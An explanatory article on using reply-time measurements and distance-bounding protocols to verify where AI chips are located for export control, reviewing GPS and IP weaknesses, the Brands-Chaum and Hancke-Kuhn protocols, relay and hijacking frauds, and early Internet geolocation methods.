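# Latency-based geolocation and distance bounding for verifying AI chip locations

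## Why a reply's travel time limits distance

Delay-based, or ping-based, location verification checks where a computer chip is by timing its reply to a message. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a few thousandths of a second cannot be on the other side of the world. Engineers first used the idea in the 1990s to check that a card or key was close to its reader, and later to locate Internet hosts and stored cloud data. Since about 2024, much of the interest has come from people who want to know which country an AI chip is in.

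They want to know because of export controls. The US government has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries since 2022. But a chip sold to a data centre in Malaysia can then be shipped to China without the seller seeing it happen. Often the chip's designer never dealt with the final buyer. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller on the way, and that each sale is a chance to divert it. Tavenner cites an estimate that over 450,000 chips reached China this way in 2024 and 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces the controls, has no reliable way to know where chips go after the first export, according to Tao Burga of the Institute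 for Progress, a think tank, in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025).

People can forge documents, and even a site visit can mislead. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege a scheme that used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for machines that had already gone to China. Cases like this create interest in a check that the chip itself can respond to. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA, which designs many of the controlled chips, announced that it will require non-US "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) to use a tool that verifies its products' identity and location.

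### Why not satellite positioning or an IP address

A chip could find its own position by GPS, as a phone does, and report it. GPS is accurate to between 3 and 100 metres in most cases, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), but the signal often fails to get through the walls and metal of a data centre. The civilian signal is also unencrypted, so a transmitter near the receiver can imitate it. IAPS cites one demonstration that cost about $200, and a University of Texas team that steered an $80 million yacht off course while the ship's instruments showed nothing wrong. The owner of a smuggled chip is better placed to fake the signal than that team was, because the owner controls the building and everything that reaches the receiver.

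Looking up the chip's IP address is weaker still. An IP address is the number other machines use to reach a device over the Internet, and look-up services match addresses to places using registration records and similar data. At best, this shows where the chip's traffic joins the public Internet. If the owner forwards the traffic through a machine in another country, as a VPN can do, the verifier sees that machine's address instead. IAPS groups IP lookup with methods that use nearby wifi networks or phone masts, and mentions a working deception against this class of methods that cost under $120.

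IAPS thinks both methods would be adequate for an owner who has little to gain from cheating and a lot to lose from being caught. They are less reliable when an owner is willing to lie, because a false GPS position can look as precise as a true one. In CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only physical inspection and ping-based checks met all four criteria. Timing is much less precise than GPS (IAPS gives a range of roughly 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the algorithm and other conditions), but it limits which false locations an owner can claim.

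### The bound

The *verifier* is the party that checks a location, and the *prover* is the device whose location is in question. To check an AI chip, the verifier uses *landmark servers*, which are trusted servers at known places. A landmark server records the time, sends the chip a message, and records the time again when the reply arrives. The difference is the *round-trip time*, or RTT. Both readings come from the landmark's own clock. To time a one-way trip, the verifier would also have to trust the chip's clock, which belongs to the party being checked.

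Let $d$ be the distance from landmark to chip, $v$ the speed of the fastest signal that could connect them, and $t_p$ the time the chip spends producing its reply. The message needs at least $d/v$ to get there. The reply needs at least $d/v$ to get back. So the RTT is at least $2d/v + t_p$, and rearranging gives

$d \le v\,(RTT - t_p)/2$

This is the *distance bound*, the farthest away the chip could be. The formula relies only on each trip taking at least $d/v$, which is true for any route, so the two trips need not follow the same one.

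A verifier who subtracts too much processing time from the round trip gets a distance bound that is too small, and may wrongly conclude that a chip is on the permitted side of a border. Suppose the verifier subtracts 3 milliseconds (ms) because chips of that model usually take that long to answer, but the owner gets one to answer in 1 ms. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the extra 2 ms makes the bound 300 km too small, since the signal travels both ways. The safe amount to subtract is the shortest time in which any such chip could answer. If nobody knows that time, the verifier can subtract nothing and accept a larger bound.

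The remaining term is the signal speed, $v$. Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum, so each millisecond of RTT, after subtracting the processing time, allows 150 km of distance. In ordinary glass fibre, light travels about 200 km per millisecond, which allows 100 km.

| RTT minus processing time | Bound at vacuum speed | Bound at glass-fibre speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 150 km | 100 km |
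| 4 ms | 600 km | 400 km |
| 20 ms | 3,000 km | 2,000 km |
| 133 ms | about 20,000 km | 13,300 km |
| 200 ms | no limit | 20,000 km |

No two places on Earth are much more than 20,000 km apart along the surface. If we assume the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum, a round trip longer than 133 ms can't be used to rule out any location. If we assume the slower speed of light in optical fiber, the threshold is 200 ms.

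A distance limit based on the speed of light in glass fibre can be too short, because a chip's owner can use a faster medium, even though nearly all long-distance Internet traffic runs through glass. Saber and Jiang (2026), in *Hollow-Core Fiber in Direct-Detection Optical Networks*, analyse fibre in which light travels mostly through a hollow core. Its refractive index (the factor by which a material slows light) is about 1.003, against a little under 1.5 for glass, which cuts the delay by 31%. Microwave links are about as fast and need no cable. *cISP* (2018), a design for a low-latency Internet provider, uses them because signals travel through air at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum, and chains of radio towers can follow nearly the shortest path between two places. *Information Transmission Between Financial Markets in Chicago and New York* (2013) covers microwave networks that traders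 were already using, though the radios at each hop add some delay.

A signal takes about 6 ms to travel from a landmark to a chip 900 km away and back over a nearly straight link of this sort. A verifier who assumes the signal travelled through glass will wrongly conclude that the chip is within 600 km of the landmark.

No signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum. But using that speed instead of the speed of light in fibre makes every distance bound 50% larger, so honest chips have more trouble proving that they are where they should be. IAPS tried the calculation on real network timings and guessed that at vacuum speed honest chips would often fail to prove their location, perhaps in more than half of all cases. Each failure would be a *false alarm*, meaning an honest chip that the system fails to clear. Using the fibre speed would cause fewer false alarms but add some risk of *false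 clearance*, where the system accepts a diverted chip as being in a permitted place.

### A limit, not an estimate

The bound is a maximum distance, so the chip may be much closer. A reply that took 20 ms might come from a chip 2,000 km away on a very direct line, or from a busy chip in the next room. Queues at routers, slow software and roundabout cable routes (the ratio of the route's length to the straight-line distance is called path inflation) all add time, as does an owner who deliberately delays the reply. These delays make the bound larger, but the chip is still within it.

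People also use delays to estimate location. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) sketches a method that converts each delay into a likely distance, then combines the distances from several landmarks. One variant uses each landmark's past measurements to work out which locations are most probable. The estimate gives a much smaller region than the bound does, but it assumes that current delays arise in the same way as those used for calibration. That assumption is shaky even when nobody is cheating, because internet delays are not directly proportional to physical distance, as *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), a protocol for proving location from such delays, acknowledges.

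In IAPS's data, the average round-trip time between Seoul and Shanghai was about 356 ms, and between Seoul and Bratislava about 349 ms, although Bratislava is roughly nine times as far away. Estimating distance in proportion to delay would put Shanghai slightly further from Seoul than Bratislava. At the speed of light in glass fibre, the Shanghai delay gives an upper bound of 35,600 km, which is correct but too large to rule out any place on Earth.

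An owner who wants to deceive the verifier can delay the chip's replies. The delay can push a location estimate to a place where the chip has never been, but it only increases a distance bound, until the verifier can no longer rule out the forbidden country. IAPS suggests that the verifier treat the chip's location as unproven if a reply takes longer than a set number of milliseconds. AI Frontiers adds that a chip whose possible region spans half the globe is suspicious in itself. That may be true, but a bad network connection can have the same effect, and the verifier can't tell it from deliberate delay using the bound alone.

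### Overlapping discs

On a map, one distance bound is a disc centred on the landmark, with the chip somewhere inside it. A second landmark gives a second disc, and the chip must be where the two overlap.

This example uses invented distances on a flat map. Landmarks A and B are in a permitted country, with B 700 km due east of A. A border runs east to west, 350 km north of both, and the country beyond it is off limits. After subtracting processing time, the round-trip time is 5 ms from A and 4 ms from B. At the speed of light in glass fibre, the discs have radii of 500 km around A and 400 km around B.

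Each disc extends past the border, but their overlap stops 70 km short of it. The overlap is a lens 200 km wide that extends about 280 km north of the line between the landmarks. Combining the measurements from both landmarks therefore rules out a chip location across the border, which neither measurement could do alone.

At vacuum speed, the radii become 750 km and 600 km, and the lens extends about 560 km north, well into the forbidden country. Raising the assumed speed by 50% increases the lens's area nearly sevenfold, from roughly 77,000 to roughly 520,000 square kilometres. Overlaps are this sensitive to speed when the discs only just meet.

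A better-placed landmark makes the check work. If landmark C is 300 km south of the line and also measures 4 ms, its disc has a radius of 600 km at vacuum speed. The disc then extends 300 km north of the line and stops 50 km short of the border. C's measurement alone therefore shows that the chip is south of the border, without any assumption about cables.

Suppose the owner then delays every reply by 3 ms. C's vacuum-speed bound grows to 1,050 km and crosses the border, so the chip is no longer cleared. An owner who had really moved the chip north of the border could not make its replies arrive sooner than light allows. If the chip were 500 km past the border and directly north of C, it would be 800 km from C, and its replies could not arrive less than 5.3 ms after C sent its request.

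Sometimes the discs do not overlap. If A and B had measured 2 ms and 3 ms, their fibre-speed discs would have radii of 200 km and 300 km, with a 200 km gap between them. No location would fit both readings, so some assumption must be wrong. Either the signal travelled faster than light does in glass, a landmark's report was wrong, or the two replies came from different devices.

### Three questions about location

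"Where is the chip?" sounds like one question, but IAPS separates several, and they need very different amounts of precision.

The first question is whether the chip is near a given point, usually the data centre named on the export licence. One nearby landmark can settle this if the reply is quick enough. If the verifier accepts the chip whenever the claimed site falls inside the possible region, added delay helps a cheating owner, because a larger region is more likely to include the claimed site. IAPS gives the example of a chip in Kaliningrad, Russia, whose owner says it is about 100 km away in Gdansk, Poland. Slowed replies produce a region that covers both cities, so the chip would pass this test. It would fail if the verifier instead required the *whole* region to be close to the claimed site.

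It is easier to establish that a chip is outside a particular country, at least when that country is far away. The landmark only has to be farther from the nearest forbidden territory than the maximum distance implied by the reply time. If a landmark is 6,000 km from any restricted border, a reply within 40 ms shows that the chip is outside restricted territory, even if the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum. The chip's exact location within those 6,000 km doesn't matter. In Erich Grunewald's Malaysian example in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, officials who time the reply "can rule out that the chip is further away". Landmarks near a border need much faster replies. Qingdao, in China, is about 600 km from Seoul, so a landmark in Seoul needs a reply in under 4 ms at vacuum speed to exclude it. A landmark in Gdansk needs a reply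 in under about two-thirds of a millisecond to exclude Kaliningrad.

Finding a chip with no prior claim to test is the hardest of the three. A distance bound gives only the chip's maximum distance from a landmark, so it cannot exclude the ground right next to that landmark. Bounds therefore locate a chip precisely only where several small discs barely overlap. Any greater precision has to come from estimates, which are vulnerable to added delay. This may not matter much for export control, since the law usually depends on the answer to the second question.

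### Which device replied

A reply's travel time limits the distance to the device that sent it, which may not be the chip. An owner could run the chip in China and leave an ordinary computer in Malaysia to answer the landmark's messages, and the timing would be consistent with the chip being in Malaysia.

The remedy is *attestation*, a signed statement by which a chip proves its identity using a cryptographic key stored inside it. The landmark sends a new, unpredictable number as a challenge, the chip signs it, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A stand-in without the secret key cannot produce a valid signature, and a recording of an old reply does not match a new challenge. This works only if the key stays in the chip. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told AI Frontiers that, according to NVIDIA's public documents, the key is on the chip's own silicon,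 where removing it would take highly specialised tools. The chip also has to be switched on and connected. As Avellar and Grunewald point out, a chip in a crate or a warehouse cannot reply, so the method cannot check its location between export and installation.

The same exchange has to establish both the chip's identity and the timing, because a fast unsigned reply could come from any nearby device, and a signature with no time limit shows only that the chip exists somewhere. But signing takes time, and each millisecond of uncertainty about the signing time adds 150 km of uncertainty to the distance, assuming signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum.

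## Distance-bounding protocols for cards and keys (from 1990)

Designers of smart cards and electronic keys had to tie a timed reply to a secret key decades before anyone proposed doing so with AI chips. A door reader typically sends the card a random challenge, much as in attestation, and a correct reply shows that a device with the right key took part, but not that the device was at the door. Designers relied on the radio's short range to show that the device was nearby. *An RFID Distance Bounding Protocol* (Hancke and Kuhn, 2005) gives the nominal range of contactless cards as 10 cm to 1 m.

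A *relay attack* overcomes the short range. One attacker holds a device to the reader, an accomplice holds another near the genuine card (which may be in its owner's pocket across town), and the two devices pass on every message. The attackers don't need to learn any keys or break any codes. In *Keep your enemies close*, Drimer and Murdoch (2007) trace the idea to a puzzle that the mathematician John Conway described in 1976. Someone who doesn't know the rules of chess challenges two grandmasters by post and copies each one's moves to the other, and so either beats one or draws with both. In the late 1980s Yvo Desmedt and colleagues showed that the same method works on a payment protocol, and the attack became known as *mafia fraud*.

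Stronger cryptography doesn't stop a relay attack, because the relayed replies are genuine. But relayed messages travel farther, so they take longer. In 1990, in a paper on the "chess grandmaster problem", Thomas Beth and Desmedt proposed that the verifier measure the round-trip time. In 1993, Stefan Brands and David Chaum turned the proposal into the first concrete *distance-bounding protocol*, a cryptographic exchange that ties a timed reply to the holder of a secret key.

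### Why the timed reply is a single bit

Payment systems still tolerated long delays in 2007. Drimer and Murdoch built a fake terminal and a fake card, connected them through two laptops, and tested this relay on Chip & PIN, the UK's card payment system. With the consent of a merchant and a cardholder, they put the real card in the fake terminal and the fake card in the merchant's real terminal, and the payment went through. In another test, with a handheld reader for online banking, the relay still worked after they added three seconds of delay. In that time, a signal could travel to a card 450,000 km away, farther than the Moon, and back.

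A stricter time limit may not be enough with an ordinary card protocol, because an attacker has several ways to gain time. A card running at 5 MHz takes about 74 microseconds to send one bit, and the receiver normally reads the signal halfway through. An attacker with better equipment could read it sooner and pass it on later, gaining 37 microseconds, in which light travels 11 km. The terminal also supplies the card's clock signal. If a calculation takes the card 100 ms, running the clock 1% fast saves 1 ms, enough for 300 km of signal path, or 150 km of distance after halving for the round trip. Much of what a terminal sends is also predictable, and Drimer and Murdoch estimate that an attacker could use this to start the card on its answer 27 ms early, enough for about 8,000 km of signal path.

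Contactless cards have a similar problem. Error correction, collision avoidance and other radio functions obscure a message's exact arrival time before the software on either side sees it. Hancke and Kuhn conclude that a protocol can rely on the speed of light only if it times individual bits as they arrive, with a resolution finer than a microsecond.

The timed reply should be as short as possible, need almost no computation, and depend on something the prover can't know in advance. The shortest reply is one bit. Anyone can guess one bit correctly half the time, but a verifier can repeat the exchange until guessing every bit correctly is very unlikely.

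### Brands and Chaum's protocol

The version that assumes least about the prover has four steps:

1. **Commitment.** The prover picks $n$ random bits, $m_1, \dots, m_n$, and sends the verifier a *commitment* to them, for example a cryptographic hash. The commitment fixes the bits without revealing them.
2. **Rapid exchange.** The verifier sends a random challenge bit $c_i$, and the prover immediately returns $r_i = c_i \oplus m_i$. The symbol $\oplus$ means exclusive-or, which gives 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. The verifier times the exchange, and they do this $n$ times.
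3. **Opening.** The prover reveals the bits $m_i$, and the verifier checks them against the commitment and the replies.
4. **Signature.** The prover signs the complete list of challenges and replies with its secret key, and the verifier checks the signature.

If the prover's bits are 1011 and the challenges are 0110, the replies are 1101. The verifier computes a distance bound from the longest of the four round-trip times.

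A prover that is too far away can seem closer only by sending each reply before the challenge arrives. Once $m_i$ is fixed, the correct reply to a 0 is the opposite of the correct reply to a 1, so an early reply is right only half the time, and the chance of getting all $n$ right is $(1/2)^n$. Without the commitment, the prover could send any bit, wait for the challenge, and then claim whichever $m_i$ made the reply correct.

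Now suppose the prover is honest but far away, and an attacker with a device near the verifier wants to make the prover seem close. The attacker doesn't know $m_i$. It can guess the challenge and send it to the prover early, so that the reply is ready in time. But if the guess is wrong, the prover later signs a list containing the wrong challenge, and the verifier rejects it. Alternatively, the attacker can guess the reply and forward the real challenge afterwards. The prover then signs its own reply, which matches the guess only half the time. Either way, the attacker succeeds with probability $(1/2)^n$ over $n$ rounds, which is about one in a million for 20 rounds.

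The prover does all the slow cryptography outside the timed part. It computes the commitment before the clock starts and the signature after it stops, so signing time does not affect the distance bound. While the clock runs, the prover only has to combine two bits.

### Hancke and Kuhn's protocol

Hancke and Kuhn designed their protocol for the cheapest radio-frequency identification (RFID) tokens, which draw their power and clock signal from the reader. Such a token might need several milliseconds for a cryptographic calculation, but the timing could vary by only tens of nanoseconds. The protocol therefore does the calculation before the timing starts, and it needs no signature at the end.

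The verifier and prover share a secret key, $K$. The verifier sends a *nonce*, a number it uses only once. Both sides put the nonce and the key through a pseudorandom function, whose output looks random to anyone without the key, and split the resulting $2n$ bits into two $n$-bit registers, numbered 0 and 1. In each timed round, the verifier sends a random challenge bit. The prover replies with the next bit from the register with that number and discards the next bit from the other register. The verifier has the same two registers, so it can check each reply.

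Hancke and Kuhn give an example with eight rounds:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Register 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Challenge | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reply | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An attacker in the middle can again query the prover early with a guessed challenge. Half the time the guess is right, and the attacker has the correct reply ready. The other half of the time the prover has returned a bit from the wrong register and discarded the one the attacker needed, but a random guess still has a one-in-two chance. The probability of passing one round is therefore

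$\frac{1}{2} \times 1 + \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{3}{4}$

and the probability of passing all of them is $(3/4)^n$. Brands and Chaum's protocol does better per round because the final signature exposes every wrong guess. Here there isn't one.

A dishonest prover acting alone also succeeds with probability $(3/4)^n$, but for a different reason. It knows both registers before the timed phase. Where they hold the same bit, as in rounds 4 and 7 of the example, it can send that bit early and be sure it is correct. This happens in half the rounds on average, and in the others the prover has to guess.

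After 20 rounds, $(3/4)^n$ is still about 1 in 315. To match the security of 20 rounds of Brands and Chaum's protocol, we need $(3/4)^n \le (1/2)^{20}$, which gives

$n \ge 20 \times \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(4/3)} \approx 48.2$

So it takes 49 rounds. For a device that can complete a round in well under a microsecond, 29 extra rounds cost very little.

The $(3/4)^n$ figure also depends on the attacker having only one try at each pair of registers. An attacker who could run the prover twice with the same nonce, sending all 0s the first time and all 1s the second, would learn both registers in full. Hancke and Kuhn offer two protections. A filter can stop anyone from running the prover at double speed, so there isn't time for two runs. Alternatively, the prover can add its own nonce, which makes the registers different each time.

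#### Errors on the line

Their protocol has a bigger advantage when the radio channel is noisy. A single wrong bit makes the signature check in Brands and Chaum's protocol fail, unless the prover also sends the verifier the full list of bits that it received and sent, over a slower and more reliable channel. Hancke and Kuhn's verifier can simply accept the prover if at least $k$ of the $n$ replies are correct. An attacker then passes with probability

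$p_{FA} = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} \left(\frac{3}{4}\right)^i \left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^{n-i}$

If noise corrupts each reply with probability $\epsilon$, the verifier rejects an honest prover with probability

$p_{FR} = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \binom{n}{i} (1-\epsilon)^i \epsilon^{n-i}$

With 64 rounds and 2% of replies corrupted, a verifier that requires every reply to be correct rejects an honest card 73% of the time. Allowing four errors reduces that to about 0.9%, but raises the attacker's chance of passing from about 1 in 99 million to about 1 in 10,000. This is again the trade-off between false alarms and false clearances, although here the verifier can reduce both by adding rounds.

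### Four ways to cheat

Researchers distinguish four types of fraud by who is cheating. *Survey of Distance Bounding Protocols and Threats* (Brelurut, Gerault and Lafourcade) compares the best known attacks on 42 protocols for the first three frauds in this table. The entries for distance hijacking come from *Distance Hijacking Attacks on Distance Bounding Protocols* (Cremers, Rasmussen and colleagues), which identified it as a separate type in 2012.

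| Fraud | What happens | Brands and Chaum | Hancke and Kuhn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance fraud | A distant, dishonest prover acts alone to seem closer | Resists: success $(1/2)^n$ | Resists: success $(3/4)^n$, with an exception below |
| Mafia fraud | An outsider makes a distant, honest prover seem closer | Resists: success $(1/2)^n$ | Resists: success $(3/4)^n$ |
| Terrorist fraud | A distant, dishonest prover has a willing helper near the verifier, but keeps its key secret from the helper | Fails | Fails |
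| Distance hijacking | A distant, dishonest prover exploits an honest prover near the verifier, without its cooperation | Fails | Resists when no other distance-bounding protocol is in use nearby |

A person under house arrest might commit distance fraud by making their electronic bracelet seem closer to the base station than it is. Hancke and Kuhn's protocol can fail to prevent this fraud if the function that fills its registers has a trapdoor. Someone could design a function that passes the usual tests of pseudorandomness but fills both registers identically when given a special nonce. A prover that can choose this nonce knows every reply in advance and always succeeds. The protocol's security therefore depends on who chose the function and whether the prover can influence its inputs.

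Terrorist fraud is easy against both protocols. In Hancke and Kuhn's, the distant prover computes the two registers and sends all $2n$ bits to the helper, who answers every challenge on time. The bits don't reveal the key, so the helper can't impersonate the prover later. Some later designs make the two registers differ by exactly the key, so anyone who holds both can compute the key. Brelurut and colleagues point out that the prover can still send registers with some bits scrambled. The helper then gets most replies right without learning the whole key. This attack works best if the verifier tolerates errors.

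These defences also assume that the prover has a reason to keep its key secret. In an example from Cremers and colleagues, an attacker in a car park has stolen an employee's smart card and wants to log in to a computer that accepts only people inside the building. This attacker has no reason to keep the card's key secret.

If the system uses Brands and Chaum's protocol with signatures, the attacker in the car park doesn't need a helper inside either, because they can use an attack called distance hijacking. The attacker waits while an honest employee's card completes the rapid exchange to prove its own distance, then blocks that card's final signature and substitutes one made with the stolen card over the same challenges and replies. The verifier receives quick replies and a valid signature, but they came from different devices.

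Cremers and colleagues show that some natural-looking fixes fail. Encrypting the slow parts of the exchange isn't enough, because the dishonest prover can pose as a verifier to the honest one. Combining each reply with the prover's identity number fails if two identity numbers differ in only a few bits, since the attacker has to guess only those bits. The prover can prevent the attack, without extra messages, by including its identity in the original commitment, before anyone else knows the bits $m_i$. In Hancke and Kuhn's protocol, the replies come from a key shared with the verifier, so another prover can't claim them as its own, though a different protocol running nearby could make the attack possible again.

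If the key stays in an AI chip and the chip runs the protocol correctly, the chip is an honest prover, and its owner is in the position of the outsider in mafia fraud, which both protocols resist. If the owner can make the chip release the bits for the timed phase, but not the key itself, the situation becomes terrorist fraud, and a machine near the landmark server can answer in the chip's place. If the owner extracts the key, no distance-bounding protocol can help, because the verifier identifies the prover only by its key and can't distinguish the chip from a nearby machine with a copy of the key.

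### A smart card that measures metres

Drimer and Murdoch then built a defence against their own relay attack. To their knowledge, this defence was the first practical implementation of a distance-bounding protocol. They adapted Hancke and Kuhn's design to the wired contact between a payment card and a terminal, using 64-bit registers and nonces from both the card and the terminal. An attacker who guesses has about a 1 in 99 million chance of getting every bit right. Errors were so rare on the wire that the terminal could reject the card after one wrong reply.

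The terminal's clock ran at 200 MHz, so one tick lasted 5 nanoseconds. Light travels 1.5 m in that time, which Drimer and Murdoch give as the resolution. Their figure is cautious, since halving it for the round trip would give 75 cm. The fast, expensive parts were all in the terminal. The card ran at about 1.56 MHz, within the normal range for smart cards, and needed only two registers and a little control logic in addition to what such cards already have.

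They tested the circuit over wires 0.3, 1 and 2 m long. On the 0.3 m wire, the signal took 2.16 nanoseconds to travel one way. The terminal got the wrong bit when it read the reply 15 nanoseconds after sending the clock signal, which was too early, but got the right bit at 20 nanoseconds. This was a laboratory prototype, with the card and terminal circuits both on one programmable chip and the wires looping out and back.

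Drimer and Murdoch then calculated that an attacker with ideal equipment, whose signals travel at the speed of light and whose circuits read and send bits instantly, could be up to about 6 m away. This is much farther than the 30 cm of wire because of small allowances in the design. Signals in the wire travelled at less than half the speed of light, and an honest card needs a moment to read the challenge and let its circuits settle. The attacker's signals can use all of this time to travel farther. Drimer and Murdoch therefore recommend designing for the shortest possible wire with very tight margins.

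They treat the card's own processing delay in a similar way. The card could state its delay in signed data for the terminal to subtract, but an attacker might shorten the real delay, for instance by cooling the card. Because the delay can be under a nanosecond, the terminal could instead assume it is zero, which would make every card seem very slightly farther away than it is.

Six metres is precise enough to stop a thief from charging a diamond ring in one shop to a card in another. But the protection depends on who controls the verifier. Hancke and Kuhn note that their protocol proves the distance only to the verifier. A third party has to trust the verifier's report of the timing. Drimer and Murdoch point out that in a payment dispute, a record of a successful distance check proves little if someone had tampered with the terminal. They also warn that a bank might let new cards fall back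 to the old, vulnerable procedure in shops whose terminals don't support the new one. In the UK at that time, customers were liable for fraudulent payments that used their PIN, so the bank had limited reason to prevent this.

### Contactless payments, car keys and ultra-wideband radio

The computer scientist Tom Chothia and colleagues later applied timing to contactless payments with PaySafe, a protocol designed to stop relay attacks on cards that use EMV, the standard behind Chip & PIN. *Modelling and Analysis of a Hierarchy of Distance Bounding Attacks* (Chothia, de Ruiter and Smyth, 2018) continues the work on the frauds themselves and comes with a software tool for analysing them.

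Many cars unlock and start whenever the key is close by, so the owner may never notice a relay attack. Francillon, Danev and Čapkun tested ten of these keyless systems, and none resisted the attack, according to Avoine's *Relay Attacks and Distance Bounding Protocols in RFID Environments*.

One difficulty with fitting a distance check to existing cards and keys is that their radio signals are too coarse. The distance resolution of a radio channel is roughly

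$r = c/B$

where $c$ is the speed of light and $B$ is the channel's bandwidth, the range of frequencies that it occupies. A common type of contactless card uses about 300 kHz, which gives a resolution of about a kilometre. Ultra-wideband radio sends very short pulses that spread over a much larger range of frequencies. With a bandwidth of 500 MHz, the formula gives 60 cm. Hancke and Kuhn designed their protocol for radio of this kind, and ultra-wideband chips are now common in phones and newer car keys.

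Good resolution alone doesn't make the measurement secure. An honest receiver takes a little time to decide whether a pulse means 0 or 1, and an attacker with a more sensitive receiver can decide sooner. The attacker can also start sending a signal before knowing what value it should have, and set that value at the last moment. This affects how a designer should represent a bit. In some ultra-wideband systems, a pulse sent on time means one value and a slightly delayed pulse means the other, which adds uncertainty to the round-trip time. Hancke and Kuhn prefer pulses of opposite polarity, because they send all of a bit's energy at the same moment.

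Sound travels about a million times slower than light, so measuring distance with ultrasound requires much simpler electronics than measuring it with radio. In a protocol called Echo, the verifier sent a random number by radio and the prover sent it back by ultrasound. But attackers can carry the message most of the way by radio, which makes a distant prover seem close. Verifiers face a smaller version of this problem if they assume that Internet traffic always moves at the speed of light in glass, because an attacker could use a faster medium.

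Echo has another weakness, which is more relevant to computer chips. Sending back a random number requires no secret, so any device near the verifier can do it.

### From a wire to the Internet

When the verifier is a landmark server and the prover is a chip in a data centre, the landmark can send a 128-bit challenge all at once and time a single exchange. Cards exchange single bits partly because longer messages take them so long. At 74 microseconds per bit, a card would need 9.5 ms to send 128 bits. A 10-gigabit-per-second network link needs 13 nanoseconds, which corresponds to about 2 m of distance. If a correct reply depends on the whole challenge and on a secret inside the chip, an attacker's chance of guessing it can be as low as 1 in $2^{128}$, or about 1 in $3 \times 10^{38}$, so the difference between $(1/2)^n$ and $(3/4)^n$ no longer matters much.

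The order of steps in Brands and Chaum's protocol is still useful. A chip could commit to a secret 128-bit number in advance, combine it with the challenge using exclusive-or, send the result, and sign the record afterwards. Signing time would affect the distance bound only if the designers made the signature itself the timed reply. Including the chip's identity in the commitment would stop another chip from claiming the quick reply as its own.

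Distance bounds are much less precise over the Internet. An error of one nanosecond in the round-trip time changes the bound by 15 cm, and an error of one millisecond changes it by 150 km. Drimer and Murdoch could keep their margins tight because they designed both ends and the wire between them. They conceded 6 m to an ideal attacker, which corresponds to about 40 nanoseconds of round-trip time at the speed of light. On the Internet, the verifier doesn't control the route, and a reply from an honest device can take several extra milliseconds. An allowance of 4 ms corresponds to 600 km.

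Suppose an honest chip is 200 km from a landmark but usually replies in 6 ms because its traffic takes an indirect route. If the verifier accepts 6 ms, a diverted chip 900 km away on a nearly straight link can pass too. Adding more rounds or a longer key wouldn't help, because the diverted chip's reply would be genuine and the resulting bound of 900 km would be correct. The verifier could look for a closer landmark or a faster route to the honest chip. Hancke and Kuhn also suggest combining the bounds from several verifiers, but colluding devices could then each answer the verifier nearest to them.

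## Locating Internet hosts by delay (from 2001)

Drimer and Murdoch could measure the length of their wire, but few people know the length of an Internet route. The researchers who first tried to locate Internet hosts by delay therefore had to work out empirically how delay relates to distance. Their reasons were mostly commercial. For example, a website might want to show local advertising or restrict a broadcast to the territory it was licensed for. The hosts in their experiments cooperated by answering each *ping* (a short message requesting an immediate reply) as quickly as they could. These methods all depend on that cooperation, so a host that manipulates its delays can make them give the wrong location.

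### GeoPing

Padmanabhan and Subramanian (2001), in *An Investigation of Geographic Mapping Techniques for Internet Hosts*, suspected that delay had become a useful guide to distance in the American part of the Internet, although network engineers usually considered it a poor one because traffic took roundabout routes and waited in queues. They timed replies from 265 university web servers in 44 states, using 14 probe machines, 13 on university campuses and one at Microsoft in Seattle. They pinged each server repeatedly and kept only the shortest round-trip time, since queues can only add delay. The minimum usually stopped falling after 10 to 15 tries.

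Short delays indicated distance much more precisely than long ones. More than 90% of the hosts that replied within 5 ms were within 50 km of the probe, although the distance bound for 5 ms at glass-fibre speed is 500 km. For delays above 40 ms, a distance estimate needed a margin of at least 300 to 400 km to be right 70% of the time.

Padmanabhan and Subramanian couldn't find a formula that fitted this relationship well, so their method, GeoPing, never converts a delay into a distance. It compares patterns of delay instead. The probes first measure their delays to many hosts at known places, which gives each host a list of $N$ delays, one per probe. They then measure the target in the same way. GeoPing picks the known host whose list $(d_1, \dots, d_N)$ is closest to the target's list $(d'_1, \dots, d'_N)$, meaning the one with the smallest value of

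$\sqrt{(d_1 - d'_1)^2 + \dots + (d_N - d'_N)^2}$

and assigns that host's location to the target. Suppose three probes measure 12, 31 and 48 ms to the target. If a known server in Denver has delays of 14, 30 and 50 ms, and one in Dallas has 25, 22 and 40 ms, the formula gives 3 for Denver and about 18 for Dallas, so the estimate is Denver.

With nine probes, the median error was 382 km, and a fifth of the servers had errors above 1,201 km. Two methods that don't use delay did better on the same servers. One looks for city names in the names of routers (machines that forward traffic between networks) along the path, and had a median error of 102 km. The other, GeoCluster, groups neighbouring IP addresses and uses the locations that some of their users have entered on websites. Its median error was 28 km.

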